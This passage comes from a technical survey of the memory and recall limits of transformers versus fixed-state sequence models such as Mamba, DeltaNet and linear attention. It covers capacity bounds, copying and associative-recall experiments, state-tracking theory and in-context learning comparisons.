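pairs. Zhou's numerical example has a state of 65,536 bits and a vocabulary of 32, which gives a limit of 18,724 pairs, and Zhou concedes that this far exceeds practical recall. It is looser than that, in fact. The task draws its distinct keys from the same 32 symbols, so it can never contain more than 32 pairs, and the bound rules out nothing.

Random strings are also the worst case. A loss of 2.34 nats per token is about 3.4 bits, so ideal compression with such a model would need an average of 3.4 bits per token of ordinary text instead of 17. A state could then hold about five times as many tokens, if the model had learned to store them in compressed form.

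### How much a realistic state could hold

Take a model with 32 layers, each with a state of 256 × 4,096 values, stored at 16 bits per value:

$$32 \times 256 \times 4096 \times 16 \approx 537 \text{ million bits}$$

At 17 bits per random token, the upper bound is about 31 million tokens.

A trained model is unlikely to get near this figure, partly because of the way these models read their state. A linear-attention head with a state of 128 by 128 numbers has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular keys, so it can store only 128 arbitrary key-value pairs without interference. If each value is one of 131,072 tokens, those pairs carry 2,176 bits, less than 1% of the 262,144 bits in the head's state. The head can store more pairs if their keys overlap, but errors become more likely as pairs accumulate. Later layers can remove some of the interference because they only have to identify the nearest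 token.

Forgetting also wastes capacity. With a constant forget factor of 0.99, an entry shrinks to about 1/250 of its original size after 550 tokens. A common 16-bit number format keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so by then rounding errors in the newer entries are about as large as what is left of the old one. The model also needs part of its state for ordinary prediction, such as tracking the topic and the grammar of the sentence. How much capacity is left per unit of state has to be measured, which researchers have done on artificial tasks.

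The bound therefore does little to explain failures on short texts. A string of 500 random tokens takes 8,500 bits, less than one part in 60,000 of the state above. If a model of this size can't copy 500 tokens, as happens with some large models, the reason is not a shortage of bits. The same is true of the deficits that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured on distant AR-hits. Their models' 2.6 million state values take 42 million bits at 16 bits each, and a full context of 4,096 random tokens would take up about 0.17% of that. The cause must lie in how the models write, keep or read the information, but we can't tell which from the number of bits in the state.

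### How a small transformer copies

Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies very long strings. At each step, it uses the last *n* tokens it has produced (an *n*-gram) as the cue for recalling the next token.

In the earlier example "7 K 2 2 Q 9", a one-token cue fails because "2" appears twice. Using *n* = 2 is enough, because "K 2" is followed by "2" and "2 2" is followed by "Q".

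The first layer labels each position with the *n* tokens before it. One attention head averages the last $t$ tokens by giving them equal weight, and another does the same for the last $t+1$ tokens. Subtracting $t$ times the first head's output from $(t+1)$ times the second's leaves exactly the token $t$ places back. A set of such heads can recover each of the preceding *n* tokens separately.

The second layer compares the most recent *n* tokens with all the labels. The matching position gets the highest score, and every other position falls short by at least a small fixed margin. If the weights multiply all the scores by a large enough constant, the exponential in softmax turns that margin into nearly all of the weight, and the head outputs the token stored at the matching position. (Special markers at the start of the source and at the copy signal take care of the first *n* tokens, for which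 there is no complete run yet.)

The method can fail only if the source contains the same *n*-gram twice. For a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of size $D$, the probability of such a repeat is less than $L^2 D^{-n}$. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and *n* = 3, this is below 1 in 2,000 even for a string of a million tokens. Each additional token in the *n*-gram divides the bound by the vocabulary size, so the model's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. Ordinary text repeats phrases far more often than random strings do, so it needs longer *n*-grams, and a document that contains the same long clause twice could still cause an error.

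The counting bound still applies. The transformer satisfies it because its cache grows with the text, and Jelassi and colleagues show that their construction uses memory within logarithmic factors of the minimum needed for copying.

### Thinking step by step does not restore lost information

Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025) asked in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)* whether chain of thought could make up for a small memory.

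If a model reads a text before it sees the question and cannot reread the text, everything it then writes depends only on its stored state and the question. If that state has too few bits to answer every possible question, some answers will be wrong, however long the chain of thought is.

Wen and colleagues applied this kind of argument to four tasks: returning the token at a given position, associative recall, completing a phrase that occurred earlier, and deciding whether a given token occurred more than a given number of times. In each task, the query comes after the text. Counting a token known in advance takes only a running total, but here the model receives the token to count only after it has read the text. A recurrent model whose memory in bits grows more slowly than the input fails all four tasks once the input is long enough. A transformer of constant size can solve them if the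 precision of its numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Some problems require retrieval even though they involve no explicit lookup. One example is deciding from a list of a graph's edges whether the graph is a tree (connected and without loops). Wen and colleagues proved that recurrent models with too little memory also fail at this task.

Chain of thought gives a recurrent model more steps of computation. Under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, this lets small recurrent models solve some problems they otherwise couldn't. However, they still can't go back to the text. Wen and colleagues proved that adding either a tool that searches the text or a single attention layer at the end of the network is enough to fix this in principle. With either addition and chain of thought, a recurrent model can solve any problem solvable in polynomial time.

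These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. For the 537-million-bit state above, the limits they prove might not apply until the input reaches tens of millions of tokens, so they don't explain failures on short texts.

### A separation for in-context learning

In-context learning doesn't always require much memory. In the earlier example, five running totals were enough to fit a line. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) separates the parts of the problem by studying a regression task that also requires the model to look things up.

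Each sequence has a hidden vector $\theta$. At every step the model receives a new input vector, one of $R$ keys, and a response. The response is the product of $\theta$ and the most recent earlier input vector with the same key, plus noise. To predict the next response, the model must pair past responses with the right vectors, estimate $\theta$ from those pairs, and find the vector that the next key refers to.

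The measure of performance is cumulative regret, the model's total squared error over $T$ steps minus that of the best possible predictor. The average excess error per step falls to zero as $T$ grows if regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but stays constant if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Two layers of softmax attention can achieve the $\sqrt{T}$ rate with a width proportional to $\log R$, where $R$ is the number of keys. State-space models whose gates depend on the input through a sigmoid (a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1) need a total width of at least about $R/\log R$, and a width proportional to $R$ is enough. Going from a thousand keys to a million doubles $\log R$ but multiplies $R$ by a thousand. Linear attention of fixed depth cannot achieve the rate at any width, and neither can state-space models without the sigmoid in their gates.

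The lower bound covers several kinds of state update, including one forget factor per head, one per channel, and the delta rule. Unlike the counting bound, it holds even if the numbers in the state have unlimited precision, so it reflects how these models use their state as well as how many bits it holds.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, though. The depth is fixed, and only the first layer's update may depend on the input, whereas every recurrent layer in Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet has an input-dependent update. The theorem's models also lack feedforward networks, which process each position separately and nonlinearly and which practical language models place between their sequence mixers. The inputs are Gaussian, and the keys arrive in shuffled cycles.

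Experiments suggest that the result extends somewhat beyond these assumptions. Arda and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and Mamba-2 models to predict rewards in a related task. A model scored 0 if it did no better than ignoring the history and 1 if it matched the best possible predictor. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width a transformer needed to reach 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose rapidly.

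State-space models needed less memory than transformers when the relevant vector was always a fixed number of steps back. A state-space model can find such a vector with a short convolution and keep its estimate of $\theta$ in a small state, while attention needs a window that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ to average out the noise. In the fixed-delay experiments, the smallest transformer to reach 0.8 used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 model. So the disadvantage of state-space models in this setting comes from lookup by content. They are at least as good as transformers at accumulating evidence, which is the part of the task that most resembles learning from examples.

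### Recall with few parameters

The missing feedforward networks matter because Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024) obtain a much more favorable result by including them in *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*. They argue that a state-space layer with fixed filters, which amounts to a long convolution, can imitate attention's ability to select a token by its content when it has feedforward networks before and after it. According to their theorems, two such layers can copy and do associative recall with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size (and, for copying, of the string's length and the inverse of the permitted error).

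Their copying result bounds the number of parameters, which the counting bound does not restrict, although they describe the result as avoiding the need for memory that grows in proportion to the length of the string. Their filters extend over the entire input. In the recall construction, information about the stored pairs reaches the final position only through a limited set of sums, so with many pairs the numbers in those sums would need far more digits than any practical format provides.

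The number of parameters is also small only for astronomically large vocabularies. For recall, the bound on the network's dimensions is proportional to $\log^{13} D$, where $D$ is the vocabulary size. An earlier construction that Nishikawa and Suzuki cite has a bound proportional to $\sqrt{D}\,\log^2 D$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and natural logarithms, the first expression is about 28 trillion and the second about 26,000. Their result is good evidence that a state-space layer should be judged together with the network around it, but it doesn't show that a practical model with a small state can recall long lists.

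### What transformers cannot track

Transformers also have a theoretical weakness in state tracking. Suppose a program assigns the numbers 0 to 4 to five variables, repeatedly swaps the values of two variables, and finally prints the value of one of them. A recurrent model needs very little memory to track this, because it can keep the five current values in its state and update them at each swap, however many swaps there are.

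A transformer of fixed depth can't track swaps of five objects through arbitrarily long programs unless two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, and most theorists believe they are different. TC⁰, the smaller class, contains problems that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve, and fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in this class. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, and tracking swaps of five objects is among its hardest problems. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention can access all the swaps at once but can't combine them in a way that is fully sensitive to their order.

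Only some recurrent models escape this limitation. Mamba and the earlier state-space model S4 are also confined to TC⁰, because their updates only rescale each part of the state separately. The delta rule can mix parts of the state, but in its usual form it can't swap them. Before it writes a new value, it multiplies the old state by the matrix $I - \beta k k^\top$. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 1$, this is

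$$I - kk^\top = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{while} \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left replaces two entries by their average, which destroys the difference between them. Doubling the second term gives the matrix on the right, which swaps the two entries. Merrill and colleagues built this change, known as allowing negative eigenvalues, into Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, another hybrid, do not use it.

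A hybrid can also solve problems that neither of its components can solve alone. One example is predicting the output of a program that swaps five pointers many times and then uses one of them to look up a bit in a long list. The model has to track the pointers and recall the bit. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid with negative eigenvalues can do this with a single switch between recurrent and attention layers, in either order. A recurrent model lacks the memory for the list, and a transformer can't track the pointers if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

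Chain of thought makes up for the transformer's weakness in state tracking, because a transformer can write down intermediate values and read them again later. With enough such steps, it can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation. But chain of thought can't recover information that a recurrent model has already dropped from its state.

This limit also concerns arbitrarily long inputs. Combining swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes about ten rounds for 1,024 swaps. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a transformer with a few dozen layers handling a program of that length.

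### What can exist and what training finds

An impossibility theorem applies to every model that meets its assumptions, regardless of training, while a construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may never find those weights. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own theory and add that even when a recurrent model's state is large enough for the context, the model may still not learn to use that state.

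Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid to read a list of bits and return the one at a given position. With 128 bits, the transformer and the hybrid were perfect or nearly so, while the recurrent model was right 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Storing 128 bits takes only eight 16-bit numbers. The recurrent model, which used Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, tracked swaps almost perfectly, so it had learned to use its state for that task but much less well for retrieving a bit by position.

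Arda and colleagues tested more directly the difference between what a model can represent and what it learns. They trained one-layer transformers and Mamba-2 models on two prediction tasks. In one task the best predictor weights all past observations equally, and in the other its weights decline exponentially with the age of the observation. The transformers learned flatter weights than Mamba-2 on both tasks. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's on the task with equal weights, and the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the other. When Arda and colleagues repeated the training from initial parameters that favored the solution each model had tended to miss, most of both gaps disappeared, although the architectures were unchanged.

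An architecture can therefore make a solution hard for training to find even when one exists. If that is why a model recalls poorly, different training could improve its recall without enlarging the state, as Lindqvist and Orvieto's retraining did to some extent. Training cannot fix poor recall caused by a state that is too small.

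## Tests on artificial tasks: recall, copying and learning from examples

With an artificial task, an experimenter can set exactly how much a model must remember and train it only on that task. Such tasks can show how much of its state a model can use, and whether a model fails because its state is too small or because it hasn't learned the task.

### Recall

Before *Zoology*, the usual test of associative recall showed almost no gap between architectures. The model read a list of pairs made from fewer than 50 symbols, followed by a single query. Given "A 4 B 3 C 6 E 2 B", for example, it had to answer 3. Gated convolutions solved this for most sequence lengths. Because the same architectures had large deficits on AR-hits in the Pile, Arora and colleagues concluded that the test was too easy. Real text requires many recalls at varying positions in a single passage, from a vocabulary larger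 than the model's width.

Their replacement is multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. A very short example is "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A C F E B". The first ten tokens state five pairs, the last five are queries, and the correct outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. These answers appear 9, 6, 5, 4 and 11 tokens before their queries. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorize them during training.

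The varying distances are a problem for convolutions because their weights don't adapt to the input. Arora and colleagues showed by proof and experiment that the width of a gated convolution has to grow in proportion to sequence length. Attention solved the task at a width that did not depend on length.

*Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found a similar requirement for Hyena but not for Mamba. On sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs, a one-layer Hyena needed a width of 1,024, while a one-layer Mamba needed only 64. Mamba's state holds several numbers for each unit of width, so width understates its memory.

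Lindqvist and Orvieto measured recall against state size instead. They trained softmax attention and six kinds of fixed-state layer on MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. Softmax attention solved every setting. The fixed-state layers, with 1,024 numbers in the state, differed in how fast they learned, but they all approached a limit of about 32 retrieved pairs. For plain linear attention and DeltaNet, the number of retrieved pairs $n$ grew in proportion to the state size $S$:

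$$n \approx \frac{S}{32}$$

Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs rose, as expected if stored pairs increasingly interfere with one another. Lindqvist and Orvieto also varied the number of parameters about sixteenfold and rearranged the heads while keeping $S$ fixed. Most of these models stayed close to $S/32$, so adding parameters did little to make up for a small state.

Each value is one of 4,096 tokens, which takes 12 bits, so this result means that a layer recalls about 0.38 bits per number in its state. With a vocabulary of 32,768, the capacity fell to $S/36$, but each value then takes 14 bits, which gives 0.39 bits per number. Both figures are a small fraction of the 16 bits that a number typically occupies, so the practical limit is far below the counting bound.

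At larger scale, the law predicts that one layer of their language models, with 131,072 state values, can hold about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of this size on a gradually increasing number of pairs, up to 4,096 in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs, and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018.

A text of 4,096 tokens contains 4,095 pairs of adjacent tokens, so one such layer could learn to store most of them, even without knowing which would recur. The language models have 20 such layers, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain their deficit on distant AR-hits, unless ordinary prediction takes up nearly all of the state.

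### Copying

Jelassi and colleagues trained models from scratch to copy random strings of letters. The transformers and Mamba models had about 160 million parameters, and the LSTM had 40 million because larger ones were too hard to train. A copy counted as correct only if every letter was right. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-state model. The LSTM could learn to copy shorter strings but not strings of this length.

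They also trained models on strings of at most 50 letters until every model copied those perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's and the LSTM's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. RoPE, a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle depending on their position, did worse than the alternatives. The best method restricted some attention heads to the most recent tokens and gave the others no positional information. With it, a transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

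Mamba failed just above 50 letters, probably because it had learned a procedure that worked only for the lengths it was trained on. Lack of memory can't explain the failure. A random string of 300 letters takes only about 1,400 bits to store, and Mamba did learn to copy strings that long when it was trained on them.

The transformer's procedure resembled the *n*-gram lookup in Jelassi and colleagues' theoretical construction. They inserted a second copy of a short stretch of letters into each string, usually with a different letter after it. Accuracy changed little when the repeated stretch had up to four letters, but began to fall at five. This suggests that the transformer was finding its place by matching about five letters.

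Fixed-state models do well when they are given the search target before the text. In a task related to copying, the model had to find a given *n*-gram in a string and output what followed it. When the *n*-gram came after the string, models trained on strings of at most 30 tokens performed as they had in copying, with the fixed-state ones failing on longer strings. When the *n*-gram came first, the fixed-state models handled longer strings perfectly and beat two of the transformer variants.

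Lindqvist and Orvieto found that copying capacity scales much like recall capacity. Single fixed-state layers correctly predicted about $S/30$ tokens of a random sequence, close to the $S/32$ pairs they retrieved in MQAR. This fits the idea that copying is a chain of recalls. But their test was more lenient than Jelassi and colleagues'. It used teacher forcing and froze the state while the model produced the copy, so the copy could not overwrite the source.

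### Learning from examples

*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) tests whether models can infer a function from examples. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a function the model has not seen before ($x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2)$ and so on), and the model has to predict the output for the next input. Park and colleagues trained small transformers and Mamba models from scratch on one family of functions at a time and compared them mostly at equal training compute. They also included a version of MQAR in which keys and values are random vectors.

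| Task | Better architecture |
|---|---|
| Linear functions of 20 inputs | About equal |
| Linear functions in which only 3 of 20 inputs matter | About equal |
| Small neural networks | About equal |
| Small neural networks, with intermediate results shown | About equal |
| Linear functions, with 90% of examples replaced by one fixed dummy | Mamba |
| Parity of 2 out of 10 inputs | Mamba |
| Linear functions, with half the examples replaced by varying misleading ones | Transformer |
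| Decision trees | Transformer |
| MQAR with vectors | Transformer |

Results on in-context learning are much more mixed than those on recall and copying. Mamba equals or beats the transformer on six of these nine tasks. One of the other three, MQAR, is a recall task that Park and colleagues do not count as in-context learning.

The largest difference in Mamba's favor was on parity. Each input is a list of ten numbers, all 1 or −1, and the output is the product of two of them, whose positions stay the same within a prompt. There are only 45 possible pairs, so a model could solve the task by storing one bit per pair to record whether that pair still fits the examples. A two-layer Mamba was enough to solve it, but transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing after a million training steps.

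This was presumably a failure of training, because a transformer can represent a solution. One attention layer can join each input to its output, a feedforward network can check all 45 pairs, and another attention layer can average the results over the examples. Park and colleagues also found that a transformer with a Mamba block in place of its positional encoding learned parity almost as efficiently as Mamba. Transformers, too, can therefore be at a disadvantage because of difficulty in training.

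Artificial languages also give conflicting results. Park and colleagues used GINC, a dataset generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token in each). With 64 examples in the prompt, an LSTM reached 96.4% accuracy, Mamba 87.1% and a transformer 84.2%, though the uncertainty is large enough that Mamba and the transformer may be equally accurate. The transformer had lower perplexity than Mamba (4.14 against 4.57) but did not learn better from the examples.

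The transformer did clearly better than Mamba and an LSTM on RegBench, a test that Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each prompt contains strings from a new artificial language, defined by a randomly generated finite automaton, and the model has to continue with tokens that the language allows. In Park and colleagues' comparison, the transformer scored 92.6% after 15 passes through the training data, Mamba 69.4% and the LSTM 51.0%. After 120 passes, the scores were 98.9%, 87.8% and 73.5%, so more training roughly halved the gap between the transformer and Mamba.

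Recall may account for much of the transformer's advantage on RegBench. Jelassi and colleagues report that Akyürek and colleagues attributed the advantage to attention heads that look up earlier occurrences of the latest *n* tokens. If those tokens appeared earlier in a string from the same language, the token that followed them is probably allowed again. This lookup helps much less in linear regression, where a running summary is enough.

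### Too little memory or too little learning

Many of the failures above occurred well below the capacity limit, so researchers have asked whether better training would remove them. Okpekpe and Orvieto ran more than 3,000 experiments to see how much the results depend on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. On MQAR, attention worked across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero for most rates and close to perfect within a narrow range, which the search in *Zoology* could miss. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width.

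They found the same sensitivity when they repeated the copying experiment with Jelassi and colleagues' code. The shape of the network also mattered. A Mamba model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the shape Jelassi and colleagues had used, reached 16% accuracy, while one with 12 layers and a width of 1,408 reached 100%. Both had 150 million parameters. If both stored the same number of values per unit of width, the deeper model had about 45% more state in total, so a shortage of total memory doesn't explain its lower accuracy. Either copying depends on the amount of state within a single layer, or the wider model is easier to train.

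The initial parameter values also matter. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, noticed that the outputs of Mamba layers trained to copy tended to depend only on recent tokens. They set the initial forgetting factors close to 1, so that the layer at first behaves much like plain linear attention. They also made the initial query and key projections similar, so that a token's query tends to match the keys of related tokens. For Mamba-2, they also initialized the short convolution to pass its input through unchanged.

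With this initialization, a small Mamba learned within a few hundred training steps to copy, with reasonable accuracy, strings twice as long as those in training. Jelassi and colleagues' models had needed tens of thousands of steps. Mamba-2 with this initialization and a state dimension of 32 did about as well on longer strings as it did with the default initialization and a state dimension of 512. It could also learn to copy strings of around 4,000 tokens, whereas with the default initialization it had struggled at 1,000. In MQAR, the longest sequences it could learn went from about 900 tokens to 1,800.

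Most of the hundredfold difference in the number of training examples may therefore come from Mamba's default settings. But Trockman and colleagues say that even with better initialization, Mamba couldn't handle strings much longer than those in training, while Jelassi and colleagues' best transformer copied strings 20 times as long as those it was trained on.

Some fixed-state layers also learn to forget information they need. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers with equal state sizes to copy 4,096 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000.

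| Layer | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention, one forgetting factor per head | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention, one factor per channel | 66.8% |
| KDA, one factor per channel | 48.5% |

In the trained KDA layer, 44% of the channels lost half their content in less than one token, so they could not store anything over a distance. Gated DeltaNet has one forgetting factor per head and learned to forget almost nothing. KDA could have represented the same solution by setting all its factors to 1, but training did not find it. Switching off forgetting in the trained KDA layer reduced its accuracy to 0.4%, presumably because the rest of the layer had adapted to the learned factors. These results come from one training run per layer, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

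In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, fixed-state layers leveled off near $S/32$ even after long training at the best learning rate, on tasks that softmax attention solved completely. Difficulty of training explains most of the failures well below that limit, but state size becomes a constraint once there are more items than the state can hold. Okpekpe and Orvieto's conclusion that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train, and not in expressive power, is therefore too strong as a general claim.

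### How models connect a key with its value

Two models can give the same answers in different ways. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, examined how small two-layer models solve recall with 32 pairs and a single query. (The lead author is Aryaman Arora, not the Simran Arora of *Zoology*.) They replaced the relevant key in the input with a different token, which normally stops the model from answering correctly. They then copied one internal vector from a run on the original input into the same place in the run on the altered input, and measured whether this restored the correct answer.

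The position where inserting a vector restores the answer shows where the model stores the information. The inserted vector is taken from between the two layers. If the vector from the value's position restores the answer, the first layer must have attached the key to the value for the second layer to retrieve. This is the two-layer method of recall already described, usually called induction. If only the vector from the query's position restores the answer, the first layer has already done the whole lookup.

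Attention and Based, an architecture that alternates short convolutions with linear attention, both used induction. Attention gave the right answer a probability of 100%, and Based gave it about 99%. Mamba reached 90% and DeltaNet 85%, and both did the whole lookup in a single layer. Hyena reached 30%, while H3 barely learned the task. DeltaNet reached 85% at widths of 64 and 256 but 56% at 128, which suggests unreliable training more than a lack of capacity.

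In Mamba, the short convolution links each key to its value. In nine of the ten trained models with non-negligible accuracy, information about the key went to the position just after the value, which holds the next key. The convolution at that position covers both the earlier key and its value, so the layer can write them into the state together. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues removed the convolution or shortened it to one token, Mamba did not learn the task at all.

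Okpekpe and Orvieto got the opposite result. Their one-layer Mamba reached 98% on MQAR without the convolution and 99% with it. The experiments differed in several ways, including the number of queries per sequence. More queries provide more training signal, and Park and colleagues found that models trained with 16 queries per sequence recalled better than those trained with 4. This could explain the disagreement, but neither team tested it. Without the convolution, a one-layer Mamba has no direct way to write two neighboring tokens together. It would have to rely on the second token's effect on the forgetting factors, which is probably harder to learn.

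Both teams' results suggest that short convolutions are useful. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer transformer scored only 2% on MQAR, however wide they made it, but that adding a short convolution raised the score to 99%. A comparison that gives convolutions only to the fixed-state model may therefore understate what attention can do with few layers.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues also designed a task in which the key and value are not neighbors. In Associative Treecall, an artificial grammar generates strings with a tree structure, and the model has to name the symbol that a given symbol is attached to. The distance between the two varies, as it does between a verb and its subject. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture, including the transformer, at every width. It could also learn the task without convolutions, using two-layer induction. The task is a less demanding test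 of memory because it used only 20 symbols and some attachments are more common than others, which lets a model partly guess.

### What carries over to text

Success on an artificial task shows that a model can learn a skill if training rewards it directly. MQAR and copying score only the answers, so every scored token trains recall, but few tokens in ordinary text do. A DeltaNet layer that can learn to retrieve 3,442 pairs on an artificial task may learn to retrieve far fewer in a language model, and the artificial result can't be used to predict how many.

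A failure on an artificial task is also hard to interpret, because it may be due to the learning rate or the initialization. It is more convincing evidence about the architecture if it persists across many training settings and follows a regular law, as the limit near $S/32$ does. Beyond that limit, a state will be too small even under favorable training, at least for random pairs; Lindqvist and Orvieto's layers copied ordinary text more accurately than random tokens.

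Rankings of architectures on artificial tasks transfer poorly to real text. KDA copied the fewest tokens in the single-layer test, but among the four fixed-state language models it had the smallest deficit on AR-hits. LSTMs did best on GINC, although transformers predict real text better. Park and colleagues caution that their results might differ for larger models trained on text, because they compared small models, mostly on tasks without language.

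A task's design can also hide a weakness. Gated convolutions passed the older single-query test, which wrongly suggested that they would match attention at recall in real text. MQAR revealed the gap, but Arora and colleagues designed it after seeing that gap in the Pile.

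## Large language models trained side by side

Researchers have compared large transformers and fixed-state models trained on the same ordinary text to see how well each architecture learns these skills at a realistic scale. The models usually get no further training for the test.

### Copying and phone books

Jelassi and colleagues compared existing Pythia transformers with the original Mamba models, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Different teams had trained the two families, but on the same text collection, the Pile, and with the same tokenizer. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia at a given size, so worse average prediction can't explain any weakness Mamba has at copying.

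In the copying test, the prompt contained a passage of web text twice, followed by the passage's first word, and the model had to produce a third copy. The smallest Pythia model did far better than the largest Mamba model, which has about seven times as many parameters. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words in each passage, both architectures got worse, but Mamba's performance fell more, and even the largest Mamba model failed on every 300-token passage. Shuffled text is harder to compress, so shuffling should affect a model that relies on a compressed version of the passage more than one that can look up the original tokens. But 300 tokens would probably have taken up only a small part of Mamba's state.

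The phone-book test combines recall with a little copying. The prompt lists names with telephone numbers, gives two example questions with answers, and asks for one more person's number. On lists of 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model again beat the largest Mamba model. Jelassi and colleagues also used SQuAD, a standard reading test that asks questions about a paragraph. The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. These scores are noisy because there were only 50 questions for each length.

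Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) ran a larger and more closely controlled comparison in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same training settings. They also trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model on 3.5 trillion tokens. The comparison matches data and approximate size but not perplexity. On five tests of common sense and school science, the models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens averaged 67.9% (transformer), 68.1% (Mamba) and 68.6% (Mamba-2).

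The transformer looked up phone numbers almost perfectly in lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training contexts. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 still couldn't reliably give the right number when the list exceeded 1,000 tokens.

The wrong numbers were usually close to the right ones, with several correct digits in the right places. So the state contained some information about the entry, but not enough for an exact answer. Either overlap between stored entries or gradual forgetting would produce errors like these.

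Waleffe and colleagues also named the person before showing the list, so the model could in principle ignore every other entry. This helped, but the fixed-state models still failed on lists shorter than 4,096 tokens. The small fixed-state models that Jelassi and colleagues trained directly on a similar task had handled this order perfectly. Apparently the architecture can learn to pick out one requested item and retain it, but training on ordinary text hadn't taught the larger models to do this reliably.

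A phone number is only ten digits long, so this test provides little evidence about copying long passages. The main evidence on that from large models is the comparison of Pythia and Mamba, which covers only models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and only the first version of Mamba.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The results for few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples, are less clear. Waleffe and colleagues tested it with MMLU, an exam in which the model reads a question and four answers labeled A to D and has to choose a letter, so guessing scores 25%. In the five-shot version, five solved questions come before the one the model has to answer.

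| Model and training tokens | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1.1 trillion | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| Mamba, 1.1 trillion | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Mamba-2, 1.1 trillion | 28.9% | 29.2% |
| Transformer, 3.5 trillion | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mamba-2, 3.5 trillion | 47.3% | 48.7% |

After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the examples raised the transformer's score by 8 points but made almost no difference to the fixed-state models' scores, which were barely above chance.

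The fixed-state models did have the knowledge, however. Waleffe and colleagues repeated the exam without listing the options, and scored each model by which answer text it assigned the highest probability after the question. With five examples, the transformer scored 39.2%, Mamba 39.3% and Mamba-2 38.2%. The fixed-state models had difficulty with the multiple-choice format, which requires a model to compare four answers and then produce the letter beside the best one. Connecting an answer to its letter resembles associative recall, although there are only four pairs and they are close by.

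After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, most of the gap on MMLU disappeared. Mamba-2 was ahead without examples in the prompt and 1.4 points behind with them. More data may not be the only reason, because Waleffe and colleagues also used batches four times as large and a peak learning rate three times as high in the longer runs. These runs narrowed the deficit on MMLU much more than the deficit on phone books.

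The examples still helped the transformer more, raising its MMLU score by 4.4 points compared with 1.5 for Mamba-2. This is weak evidence that the transformer learns better from examples, because Mamba-2 started with a higher score and may have had less left to learn about the format. MMLU is also a limited test of in-context learning. A solved law question doesn't contain the answer to another one, so the examples mostly show the model what kind of response to give.

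The TREC test is closer to the film-review case, because the model sees many questions labeled by type and has to label a new one. After 3.5 trillion training tokens, the transformer scored 68% and Mamba-2 scored 54%. But the prompts averaged about 7,100 tokens and the training contexts were 4,096 tokens long, so the scores also depend on how well each model handles prompts longer than its training contexts.

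### A pair matched on perplexity

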